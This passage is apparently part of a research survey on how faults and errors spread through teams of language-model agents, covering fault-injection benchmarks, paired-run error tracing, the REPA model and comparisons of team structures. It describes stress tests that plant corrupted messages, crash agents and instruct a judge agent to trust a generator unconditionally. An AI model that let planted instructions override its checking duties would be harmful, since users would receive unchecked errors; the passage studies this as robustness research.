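| Final success rate (*S*) | Runs with a reaction that solved the task ÷ runs with a reaction | 36 ÷ 50 = 72% |

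Local success is higher than final success because some runs failed even after the team had corrected the fault. That can happen if another agent has already used the wrong information, or if the repair leaves out something that a later step needs.

The robustness score also depends on runs in which nobody reacts. If *U* is the share of those runs that end correctly, which is 6 ÷ 30 or 20% in the example, then when the planted faults cover exactly the previously solved tasks:

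*RS* = *O* × *S* + (1 − *O*) × *U*

A team can therefore get a high robustness score without reacting to any of the planted faults, if most of them are harmless. If the team reacts in every run, the occurrence rate *O* is 100% and the robustness score equals final success, so reporting both is redundant. This happened with the unclear roles and blind trust, because Jia and colleagues counted every run with changed agent instructions as a reaction. MetaGPT and Camel therefore had an occurrence rate of 100% under blind trust, even though they failed every task.

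The researchers tested three systems, each on its own set of tasks. MetaGPT wrote code for 164 programming problems, Camel did 251 shopping tasks in a simulated web shop, and Table-Critic answered 400 questions about tables. Table-Critic's generator proposes an answer, its judge checks the answer, and its refiner corrects any error the judge finds. All three systems ran once with GPT-5 and once with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. Without planted faults, accuracy ranged from 33.0% for Camel with DeepSeek-V3 to 99.0% for MetaGPT with GPT-5.

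| Fault | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | MetaGPT: above 93% |
| Missing information | MetaGPT: above 90%; Camel: about 67% |
| Impossible plan | Table-Critic: above 89%; MetaGPT: 44% to 56% |
| Unclear role | Table-Critic: 79% to 91%; Camel: 61% to 70%; MetaGPT: 24% to 32% |
| Hallucination | MetaGPT: 23% to 45% |
| Contradictory or vague task | Table-Critic: 17% to 41%; MetaGPT: at most 14% |
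| Blind trust | Table-Critic: 6% to 71%; MetaGPT and Camel: 0% |

MetaGPT handled the redirected messages well because its software filters out duplicate and irrelevant messages before an agent reads them. Missing information did little harm because its agents can look up what they lack in a shared pool of past messages, which Camel doesn't have. MetaGPT did badly with impossible plans, which stop the whole chain, while Table-Critic's judge can send faulty work back for correction.

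Jia and colleagues conclude that closed loops like Table-Critic's neutralize over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse. This figure seems to refer to the 45-point gap on impossible plans between MetaGPT (44%) and Table-Critic (89%). But MetaGPT wrote code, while Table-Critic answered questions about tables, where a bad plan may be easier to repair. Adding a similar loop to MetaGPT and rerunning the same programming problems would test the loop's effect more directly.

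One planted fault changes "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately". No team of agents could reliably guess the original request, and some systems had no way to ask the user. The score for this fault therefore partly measures whether the developers provided a way to ask, and a low score on a vague task does not necessarily mean that the team is fragile.

Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust the generator unconditionally, then planted errors in the generator's reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 70.61% of the tasks it had solved before (about 221 of 313). Surprisingly, with the stronger GPT-5, it solved only 6.32% (22 of 348). The researchers explain that GPT-5 obeyed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answers anyway. They report that the GPT-5 judge accepted faulty reasoning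 in 93.68% of failed cases, but this is probably the share of all cases, since it is exactly 100% minus 6.32%.

The blind-trust fault instructs the checker not to check, so the result mainly shows how strictly each model follows instructions, not how well it finds mistakes. Developers may have good reasons to tell an agent to trust a source, such as a database they have already verified. In that case, a model that ignored the instruction would be less reliable but would score higher on this test. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-V3 when the fault was a hallucination and the agents' instructions remained intact. In MetaGPT, GPT-5 solved 45.34% of the tasks it had previously solved, compared with 23.29% for DeepSeek-V3.

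All of these scores come from a single run per task. Chance probably lowers Camel's most, since it solved only about a third of its tasks in the clean runs. Some of those successes may have been lucky, and Camel might not have repeated them even without a fault.

### Lost, late and incomplete messages

A message can also cause trouble by arriving late, twice or not at all. Zhou and colleagues studied these faults and damaged messages. They ran each of 100 tasks, from shopping websites to repairs of real software, with three language models and three team structures. In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, and the worker sends evidence to a verifier, which passes it to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat team adds a direct link from the worker to the decision agent. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gives the worker its task, then checks the evidence and makes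 the decision itself.

When the researchers disturbed the network, 36% of 3,600 runs showed no symptom in the agents' messages. Damaged packets mostly had no effect. Duplicated packets did not lead to duplicated messages, although the same message could arrive twice when a program retried a request. The researchers therefore planted faults directly in the messages that agents receive for the main experiment.

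Of 15,882 runs with such faults, 80.2% ended in failure. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of its runs, the sequential team in 3.3% and the hierarchical team in 3.2%. This does not necessarily contradict the ranking by Huang and colleagues, because the two studies use the same names for different structures. The hierarchical team here has only one worker, so its supervisor, unlike a judge in MAD, has no second answer to compare with the first.

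The flat team's advantage also depends on where the researchers planted the faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent. The direct link carried a copy of that evidence made before the fault, so the decision agent could still receive it. When the researchers dropped or corrupted a message before the two paths split, the flat team's success rate differed from the other teams' rates by less than one percentage point. A benchmark with most of its faults early in the workflow would have shown almost no difference between these structures.

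The effect of losing a message also depends on whether the team can get the information again. This table shows success rates on tasks in a website's administration pages, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and only tasks that the team had solved in a clean run:

| Team | Lost request | Lost tool result | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
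| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

On these tasks, the worker calls its tools repeatedly, so it can often fetch a lost result again. The researchers examined 110 runs of the sequential and hierarchical teams in which a tool result went missing. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. The worker has stopped using its tools by the time it hands over its evidence, so evidence lost at that point stays lost unless another link carries it. On the tasks that involved a discussion forum, software repairs or office work, no team recovered from a lost request or tool result.

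The most harmful fault varied by task. In the flat team, corrupted evidence caused 99.6% of runs on shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of those on software repairs. With incomplete evidence, 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software repair runs failed. A benchmark with a different mix of tasks could therefore rank the same faults in a different order.

Zhou and colleagues also define success more strictly than many benchmarks do. For some tasks, the team of agents must support its answer with evidence it received. In one run on the forum tasks, a message lost three required pieces of evidence and the verifier accepted the message. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure. This definition makes sense if users need evidence to check an answer, but it means the failure rates are not directly comparable with those of a benchmark that checks only the answer.

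The faults they plant affect messages between agents but not the replies that agents receive from a language model's provider. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), plants faults by changing those replies, as Zhou and colleagues describe.

### Crashed agents and scrambled text

An agent can also stop working altogether. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) test this by stopping each agent with a probability of 30%, so the agents after it receive no reply. The method comes from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a computer system to see whether the rest keeps working. In other tests, they shuffle, delete or replace words in an agent's instructions or output.

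The researchers also built MA-Mesh, a system meant to survive these faults. It attaches a small program, called a proxy, to every agent. The proxies have agents review one another's work, and they trigger an agent's replacement if it doesn't answer in time or repeatedly fails review. The following results are average accuracies over three trials on 21 tasks in which the agents had to write a program with a graphical interface. All systems used GPT-4.1 mini.

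| System | No fault | Crashed agents | Scrambled instructions | Scrambled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| Challenger and Inspector | 68.1% | 4.5% | 19.3% | 47.4% |
| EvoMAC, which revises its own workflow | 72.8% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% |

The Challenger and Inspector, which had recovered 96% of the loss in one of Huang and colleagues' tests, were almost useless against crashes, because an inspector can correct a bad message but can't do the work of an agent that has stopped. MA-Mesh keeps working after a crash because it starts a new agent. When Lee and colleagues combined all the faults on a set of web programming tasks, MA-Mesh solved 49.8% of the tasks. It solved 17.6% without the reviews, 4.1% without replacing agents, and none without either.

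The comparison is uneven. Every run had to include at least one affected agent, so the single agent always crashed and its score of zero follows from the design. In teams, each agent had the same 30% chance of crashing, so larger teams had more crashes on average. Without the rule requiring at least one affected agent, an average of 1.5 agents would crash in a team of five and 0.6 in a team of two. Crashing a fixed number of agents would instead test how much each team depends on any one agent.

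Lee and colleagues designed both MA-Mesh and the test, and they assume that the proxies and the agent that arranges replacements never fail. In practice, a fault that stops an agent might also stop its proxy. They also ran a more realistic test on a cloud platform, where they overloaded processors and memory and disturbed disks and network connections. MA-Mesh was still ahead of the Challenger and Inspector, but by 8 to 26 percentage points, compared with 67 for simulated crashes in the table.

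The study also measures detection recall, the share of affected agents that a system identifies. For scrambled outputs, the Challenger and Inspector had a recall of 0.86. MA-Mesh had a recall of 0.82, although its share of tasks solved was 20 percentage points higher. Recall does not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every agent would score 1.00. According to Lee and colleagues, the Challenger and Inspector also flag outputs that are still good enough to use.

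### Which faults teams absorb

Agents usually cope well with faults that produce an error message. *AgentCheck (2026)* tested this in single agents by changing their tools' replies. On average, the five agent configurations passed about nine tests in ten when a tool failed to run properly, but only about five in ten when it ran and returned bad data. Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests single agents with timeouts, usage limits and changed data formats. Timeouts and usage limits normally produce an error message, so a good score on them is little evidence of how an agent handles plausible but wrong data.

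Teams of agents show a similar difference. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Self-collaboration used a compiler, a program that rejects badly formed code. Syntax errors reduced its accuracy from 76.2% to 75.6%, while errors in the code's meaning reduced it to 40.9%. Syntax errors did more damage in SPP and AgentVerse, but the six systems averaged 47.8% with syntax errors and 39.2% with errors of meaning.

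Zhou and colleagues checked whether failed runs gave an immediate sign of trouble, using the roughly two thirds of failures with complete records. There was no such sign in 76.2% of the failures from incomplete messages and 26.3% of those from corrupted ones. Failures from late or missing worker evidence always gave an immediate sign. Yet the sequential team still failed when its evidence went missing, because it had no other source for the correct information.

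A smaller experiment by the same researchers shows how much such a source matters. They gave teams a protection that checks evidence and, if something is wrong, fetches it again. They then corrupted the evidence in more and more places, with 18 runs for each combination:

| Corrupted evidence | Sequential team, successes without → with protection | Flat team, successes without → with protection |
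|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handoff and later attempts to fetch it again | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The protection helped the sequential team only when the second attempt retrieved correct evidence. The flat team didn't need protection as long as its direct link worked, but nothing helped once the fault reached that link too. Extra agents or links therefore add little resilience if they all depend on the same faulty source.

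Different faults also call for different protections, so a benchmark's mix of faults can decide which protection looks best. Zhou and colleagues compared evidence checks with a protection that resends lost messages and discards duplicates. Resending raised success from 0% to 100% for lost and duplicated messages but recovered none of the failures from incomplete or misattributed evidence. Evidence checks recovered all of the evidence failures but none of those from lost or duplicated messages. The experiment also included outdated messages, which did no harm. If all five faults count equally, resending averages about 81% success and evidence checks 60%. Without lost and duplicated messages, evidence checks average 100% and resending about 69%. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how often each fault occurs in use.

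A team can get a perfect final score even when its agents make errors. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the flat team succeeded in every run with a planted fault, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence. Checking the evidence eliminated these mistakes, while the final score stayed at 100%. Researchers have to follow the error from one agent to the next to see this improvement.

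## Experiments that follow one error from agent to agent

To follow an error through a team, researchers run the same task with and without a planted error and compare what each agent reads and writes in the two runs. In the company briefing, the planted error would be the $48 million revenue figure on the web page, and the reference run would use a page with the correct figure. If the second agent calculates a different growth rate in the two runs, the misprint has probably reached it. If it calculates the same wrong rate in both, it made its own mistake.

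Comparing agents' inputs as well as their outputs shows which agent stopped an error, which the final answer alone would not reveal. If an agent's input differs between the runs but its output does not, that agent contained the error. If neither differs, an earlier agent had already removed it.

As in fault injection, researchers also have to repeat runs without a planted error, because answers can change by chance.

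### One message between two agents

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a team of two agents. One agent drafts an answer, and a reviewer reads the draft together with its own evidence and gives the final answer. They hid the draft from the reviewer in some runs and showed it in others. They considered the reviewer able to solve a question alone if it answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the draft.

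Five models were each tested as the reviewer on five sets of questions, which produced 2,667 such cases. Showing the draft turned 297 of these right answers (11%) into wrong ones. In the worst combination of model and question set, the share was 32%. These percentages include cases in which the draft was right, so the share was probably higher when the draft was wrong.

In 77 of the 82 lost answers that Gong and colleagues examined, the reviewer had repeated the draft's wrong answer exactly. A merely confused reviewer would have made more varied mistakes. Chance also explains little of the loss. On a set of database questions, one reviewer lost 17 right answers when it saw the draft, but only 2 when it had the same number of attempts without it.

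The reviewers followed wrong drafts about as often when the researchers labelled the draft as unverified tool output, so they did not seem to be deferring to a colleague. Letting the reviewers answer before they read the draft did not help, and neither did telling them to prioritize their own evidence.

Hiding every draft would be a poor remedy. On three of the question sets, removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but removing right ones lowered it by 21 to 25. Gong and colleagues estimate that a filter would avoid lowering accuracy only if at least 66% of the drafts it removed were wrong on one question set, and at least 94% on another. A benchmark that showed reviewers only wrong drafts would not measure the loss from removing right ones, and would give higher scores to agents that ignored their teammates.

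### Paired runs in larger teams

Yu and colleagues apply the same method to teams with more agents. Their benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, has 1,500 questions with reference answers and supporting text, divided equally among ten settings. Three settings come from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, existing collections whose questions require facts from several documents. The other seven cover the Roman Empire, photosynthesis, DNA, black holes, the gene-editing method CRISPR, blockchain and machine learning.

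Each setting has 100 questions for fitting a model of how errors spread, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. No set of source facts appears in more than one group, so the model cannot do well by memorizing the facts. But in the seven subject settings, each set of facts is shared by five questions, so the 30 test questions in each setting cover only six sets.

The researchers built six workflows: a chain, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with a limited number of feedback rounds, and a mesh. They ran these workflows with three Qwen language models of about 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. They planted each error by having another language model change a few words in a text, such as a name, a date or a quantity. They then put the altered text either in the material the whole team shared or in one agent's input.

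A judge model then compares each agent's inputs in the two runs, and does the same for its outputs. It gives a discrepancy between 0 and 1 in each of four error channels:

- factual errors
- hallucinations
- unfaithfulness to the sources
- irrelevance to the task

A discrepancy measures change in an agent's output, whether or not the change is harmful. For example, an agent's output also changes when it warns its teammates about a false figure. The judge therefore also scores how severe the errors are in each run, but Yu and colleagues use the discrepancies to predict how errors spread.

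Counting a reported error as an asserted one can change a study's conclusion. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* re-scored a trip-planning team whose error score had risen from 0.289 to 0.554 when agents could read one another's full outputs. Three other judge models separated the wrong values that an agent asserted from those it only attributed to another source. For asserted values alone, the difference was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 mentioned the wrong destination only as another source's claim. No human has yet checked these labels, and the agents had been told to point out discrepancies, which made such reports more likely.

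Paired runs do not remove this bias. An agent can report a teammate's error only if it reads about the error, so the reports appear in only one of the two runs.

### Predicting the team's response

Yu and colleagues use the paired measurements to build a model called REPA, short for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. REPA describes each agent with two maps. The input map *A* combines the planted error and any discrepancies in earlier agents' messages into the discrepancy of what the agent reads. The response map *M* converts this into the discrepancy of what the agent writes:

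*x*(in) = *A* *f*

*x*(out) = *M* *x*(in)

Here *f* lists the discrepancies that reach the agent, from the planted error and from other agents, while *x*(in) and *x*(out) each contain four numbers, one per channel. *M* is a four-by-four table whose entries describe how strongly an error in one input channel reappears in the same or a different output channel. For example, one entry describes how strongly a factual error in the input reappears as a hallucination in the output. The researchers estimate both maps by regression on the fitting questions and allow no negative entries.

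With only one channel, the response map is a single number, the agent's gain. Suppose three agents with gains of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 form a chain in which each reads only the previous agent's output. A planted discrepancy of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 after the first agent, 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 after the second, and 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 after the third. The chain's overall gain is 0.36, and the second agent causes most of the reduction.

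An extra link can undo that containment. If the third agent also reads the first agent's output, and both discrepancies count in full, its input discrepancy is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. The final discrepancy is then 0.54, slightly more than the initial one. In general, REPA multiplies the maps along each path from the planted error to the final output, then adds the products. An agent that speaks in three feedback rounds counts as three agents, so every path ends. Unlike the growth condition of Xie and colleagues, this calculation works for short chains.

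Once the researchers have fitted the maps, they need to measure only the discrepancy where the error enters. REPA predicts all later discrepancies, so mistakes in early estimates carry forward. If the first agent's output discrepancy in the example were really 0.50 instead of 0.40, the final prediction would be too low by 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045.

The model also assumes that doubling the discrepancy in an agent's input doubles the discrepancy in its output. A real agent might overlook a small error but reject a glaring one, in which case the larger error would affect its output less. REPA predicts no difference between runs when no discrepancy is planted, so it leaves out the chance differences between ordinary runs.

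### How much accuracy the teams lost

Yu and colleagues used HotpotQA questions to measure how the altered text affected final answers. When the altered text was in the shared material, accuracy averaged over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the language model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Without planted errors, the largest model was the most accurate in every workflow, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the altered text was in the shared material.

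The difference between the two placements does not measure propagation alone, because an error in the shared material can mislead every agent directly, even if no agent believes another. When only one agent reads the altered text, its teammates can still answer from the original. The drop of 2 to 4 points may therefore depend more on what the other agents could read than on how carefully they checked messages. It is also far smaller than the near-total adoption that Xie and colleagues measured, though adopting a claim and losing a correct answer are different outcomes.

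The teams were not very accurate even without a planted error. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh and from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. A planted error cannot lower the score on a question that the team already gets wrong, so a small drop in points can be a larger proportional loss. For a team with 38% accuracy, losing 4 points means losing about one right answer in ten.

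### How well REPA predicted the discrepancies

Yu and colleagues compared REPA with three simpler methods that go directly from the planted discrepancy to the final one. The scalar method uses one multiplier for everything, the diagonal method uses one per channel, and the direct matrix also allows an error in one channel to affect another. Each method had to rank the experimental conditions by how strongly the final output responded. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted and measured orders agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The ranges cover the three Qwen models:

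| Method | Rank correlation | Average error of predicted discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.04 to 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| Diagonal | 0.09 to 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Direct matrix | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

REPA ranks the conditions much better than the direct matrix does, but it estimates the size of the discrepancy only slightly better. Its average error of 0.22 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and exceeds the discrepancy of 0.18 predicted in the three-agent example. A developer could use REPA to decide which arrangement to examine first, but not to decide whether a particular error is small enough to tolerate.

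Some of REPA's advantage in ranking may come from taking the error's placement into account, which the simpler methods don't do. Yu and colleagues fitted each simpler method to all placements at once, so it applies the same multipliers whether one agent or the whole team sees the error. Placement strongly affects accuracy, so it probably affects the discrepancies too. Fitting a separate direct matrix for each placement would show how much REPA gains from following the workflow agent by agent.

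Results also vary across the ten settings, with rank correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 (averaging 0.81) and average errors from 0.02 to 0.49. For DNA, REPA ranks the conditions well (0.93) and predicts the sizes closely (an error of 0.02). For photosynthesis, the ranking is still good (0.82), but the error is 0.39. Question difficulty does not fully explain this variation. On its own, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 25% of the questions exactly right on each of two topics, DNA and the Roman Empire, yet REPA's error was 0.02 for DNA and 0.32 for the Roman Empire.

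The measurements may also be unreliable. To check the judge, Yu and colleagues compared its scores on 200 pairs of runs with the combined scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucinations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The two reference models also agreed with each other less on hallucinations (0.75) than on factual errors (0.93). Agreement between language models doesn't rule out mistakes that they share.

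This check covers a newer scoring procedure, in which the judge grades each run separately. The prediction results come from an older procedure, in which the judge compared the two runs directly. The judge also received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. This information might have made the judge more likely to find traces of the error. Yu and colleagues say that this check does not validate the older measurements.

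The researchers chose 100 measurements per agent as a practical default because the range of estimates from 100 measurements was 19% to 24% as wide as the range from five. But averaging independent samples would reduce the width to about √(5/100), or 22%, regardless of how the agents behaved. The result shows how precisely the researchers can estimate an average, but it is little evidence of whether an agent responds in the same way to other kinds of errors.

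### Finding and repairing a disabled agent

The agent whose output changes most may only be reacting to bad input. To find the source of an error, Yu and colleagues take the decline in each agent's output and subtract the part that earlier agents' declines would explain. Suppose two consecutive agents both stop producing useful content, so each has a decline of 1. If the link between them has a weight of 0.9, the second agent has an unexplained decline of only 0.1, while the first has an unexplained decline of 1, so the method identifies the first agent as the source.

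The researchers tested this by replacing an agent's instructions so that it replied only that no answer was available. REPA located the fault in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that used only each agent's own change. False alarms fell from 23% to 5%.

However, a missing contribution is much easier to recognize than a plausible false claim. The judge only had to decide whether an agent had produced something substantive, and it counted incorrect work as present. The researchers also disabled the same agent every time, the one that generates the initial content. A rule that always flagged this agent would have found every fault, though it would also have raised false alarms in healthy runs. To show that REPA can locate faults in general, they would need to vary which agent is faulty and test false claims as well as missing work.

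In a separate repair test with the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers disabled either one or two agents in the middle of a workflow or the final agent. Each repair method could restore one agent's original instructions. Accuracy was about 17% with the fault and 31% after REPA chose which agent to restore, close to the healthy team's 32%. Choosing at random, always restoring the final agent, and restoring the agent with the largest change all did worse. REPA needed a healthy run of the same question for comparison, which a developer may not have when a deployed team fails on a new task.

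Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over a team without retrieval and used 16% more tokens. The runs contained no planted errors, so the test measures ordinary performance. Yu and colleagues did not try giving the same documents to a randomly chosen agent, so the test doesn't show whether REPA's choice mattered.

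### When errors shrink along a chain

Researchers can also follow errors that arise naturally. In one experiment, 500 chains of two or three agents answered questions on ten subjects, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers before it wrote its own. The researchers divided the answers into single claims, scored each claim with reference facts and a judge model, and matched it with the closest claim in the next answer. This shows what happens to a claim at each handoff:

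| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| It changed in some other way | 1.6% |

The experiment's amplification factor is the last agent's hallucination score divided by the first agent's, so a value below 1 means that errors shrank. The factor was 0.84 in chains of two agents and 0.64 in chains of three. The recovery rate is the share of false claims that later agents correct. Unlike the amplification factor, it distinguishes errors that were corrected from errors that merely disappeared.

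In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score improved from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. An agent can produce this pattern by deleting claims instead of correcting them. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, four of them false, and the next agent deletes two false claims and one true one. The share of false claims falls from 40% to 29%, but the answer now has five true claims instead of six.

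The shrinkage also partly reflects which model wrote last. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct third, because GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents and LLaMA's equals the final score of the three-agent chains. Scores could therefore fall from the first agent to the last simply because LLaMA hallucinates less than GPT-5.3.

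Chains that used the models in other orders help separate the two explanations. With LLaMA last, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271. With GPT-5.3 last, it was 0.326 or 0.338, still lower than the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it answered first. Reading earlier answers seems to help, but GPT-5.3's score drops by little more than half as much as the score in chains that end with LLaMA.

The design also included chains of five and seven agents and chains with planted errors. The published results cover only the chains of two and three agents, so they don't show whether errors keep shrinking in longer chains.

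Errors grew in a longer chain with a different task. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the same model processes a claim at five successive stages. Averaged over five models, the score for unsupported details rose from 0.207 at the first stage to 0.258, 0.285, 0.301 and 0.311 at the next four. The share of outputs that still meant the same as the original claim fell from 74.7% to 62.7%. Because each pipeline used one model throughout, the order of the models cannot explain these changes.

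Each stage added less than the one before. If the increases kept shrinking at about the same rate, the score would level off near 0.33. A benchmark that stopped after two stages would show the growth, but anyone who assumed from it that every stage adds the same amount could greatly overestimate the damage in a long pipeline.

The tasks may explain why errors shrank in one experiment and grew in the other. Agents can remove doubtful claims when they revise an answer, but when they pass on a claim they have more opportunity to add details than to remove them. The amplification factor also depends on a team's defences. In Jamshidi's six-agent teams, it fell from 1.34 without a defence to 1.08 when the system checked claims and isolated unreliable agents.

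### Influence that leaves no false claim

Tracing claims from agent to agent can miss an effect that paired runs detect. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) asked chains of three agents whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese officials (*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*). Every agent had the same official evidence and gave its position on a scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (in favour). In some runs, the first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of which favoured recall. These questions have no agreed right answer, so the researchers measured influence instead of error.

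Compared with matched runs without the comments, the first agent's position moved 0.171 towards recall, the second's 0.105 and the third's 0.078, less than half the first agent's shift. Here too, the later agents shifted more when all three agents read the planted comments than when only one did, by an average of 0.032.

The later agents seem to have partly returned to their own reading of the evidence. When an agent received a position that differed from the one it gave on the evidence alone, it changed the received position 42% of the time. Sending only the previous agent's position and confidence, without its reasons, reduced the later agents' average drift from 0.097 to 0.021.

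Yet a judge model found a claim from the comments in only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations. In the other 95.1%, the agent's position still moved by an average of 0.147. The explanations had become more negative in tone. A benchmark that searched the agents' messages for planted claims would have found almost no propagation in these chains, although the comments had changed the final judgement.

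## Comparisons of team structures without planted faults

A developer choosing between one agent and several needs to know how often each setup fails without planted errors. In such a comparison, agents make mistakes at their natural rate, and the final score reflects both the mistakes a team adds and those it corrects.

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent workers, a star, a mesh, and a hybrid of star and mesh. The teams usually had three workers, plus a hub in the star. The 2026 revision of the study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a language model, a topology and a set of tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all configurations used the same tools for a given set of tasks.

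The first version of the study had four sets of tasks. The agents solved the following shares of each set, averaged over the models. Some figures for independent workers are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent workers | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% (star) |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% (mesh) |
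| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% (mesh) |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Relative to the single agent's score, the results range from a gain of 80.8% (28 percentage points) for the star in financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% (40 percentage points) for independent workers in crafting.

### Why finance gained and crafting lost

A question about a company often splits into largely independent parts. One agent can study revenue, another costs and a third competitors, before the hub combines their findings. Crafting doesn't split this way, because each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. Once an agent has turned its logs into planks, a plan that still requires the logs will fail. Agents with different information about the inventory can therefore disrupt one another's plans even if each reasons correctly.

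This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results. They also rate each set of tasks for complexity and report that using a team stops improving results above a score of about 0.40. Financial analysis scores 0.407 and crafting 0.419, so the rule predicts a loss for both, including the tasks on which teams gained most. In the revision, the score depends partly on how much teams lost on those tasks, so it is unsuitable for predicting those losses.

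### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The study's most repeated claim is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central hub limits this to 4.4 times. Independent agents cannot have failed on 17.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, because single agents failed on 53% of tasks in this study. A ratio that high is possible only if the single agent fails on less than 6% of tasks.

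The task-level ratios in this table follow from the success rates that Kim and colleagues report:

| Topology | Tasks solved | Failure rate ÷ single agent's | Reported amplification | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Star | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Mesh | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

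Kim and colleagues report a task-level ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than their own averages imply. The highest ratio in the first table is only 1.9, for independent workers in crafting. In financial analysis, independent workers, the topology with the alarming figure, failed only about 0.7 times as often as a single agent.

The paper's first version encouraged the misreading by defining error amplification as the team's failure probability divided by the single agent's, then giving 17.2 as a value of that ratio. The revision instead reports 17.2 and 4.4 as values of trace-level amplification, the log-based estimate of extra work. Kim and colleagues describe this measure in words but give no formula.

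The ratio and this estimate can differ widely. In a made-up example, a single agent wastes one step on work it has to redo, while a team of three wastes 17 steps on duplicated and mismatched work, and both deliver the right answer. The team wastes 17 times as many steps, but the number of failures is the same.

Yet 17.2 is hard to explain even as a measure of extra work. Independent workers took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent, fewer than any other team, while the hybrid took more than six times as many and has an amplification of just 5.1. The first version also sorted the agents' errors into types, and its count of coordination failures for independent workers is zero, since they have nothing to coordinate:

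| Type of error | Baseline | Independent workers | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Coordination failure | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

The independent workers' error rates all lie within the baseline range and the star's are clearly lower, so none of these rates shows a 17-fold increase. In the first version, factual errors overall rose by 4.6% for independent workers and fell by 22.7% on average for teams whose agents check one another. A star can therefore "amplify" errors 4.4 times on one measure while reducing them by about a fifth on another.

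The confidence interval for independent workers, 14.3 to 20.1, shows how precisely Kim and colleagues estimated the quantity but doesn't clarify what the quantity is. We also can't use the figure to test the limit in Banu's model, which is threefold for three workers, because that limit applies to the probability of failure, not to an amount of work.

The success rates are a safer guide for developers, and they support a much smaller claim. On average across the four original sets of tasks, independent workers failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and the other teams failed about as often as the single agent.

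### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues say they gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. With equal budgets, a team could not do better simply by working longer. However, other figures in the paper conflict with their statement about the budgets.

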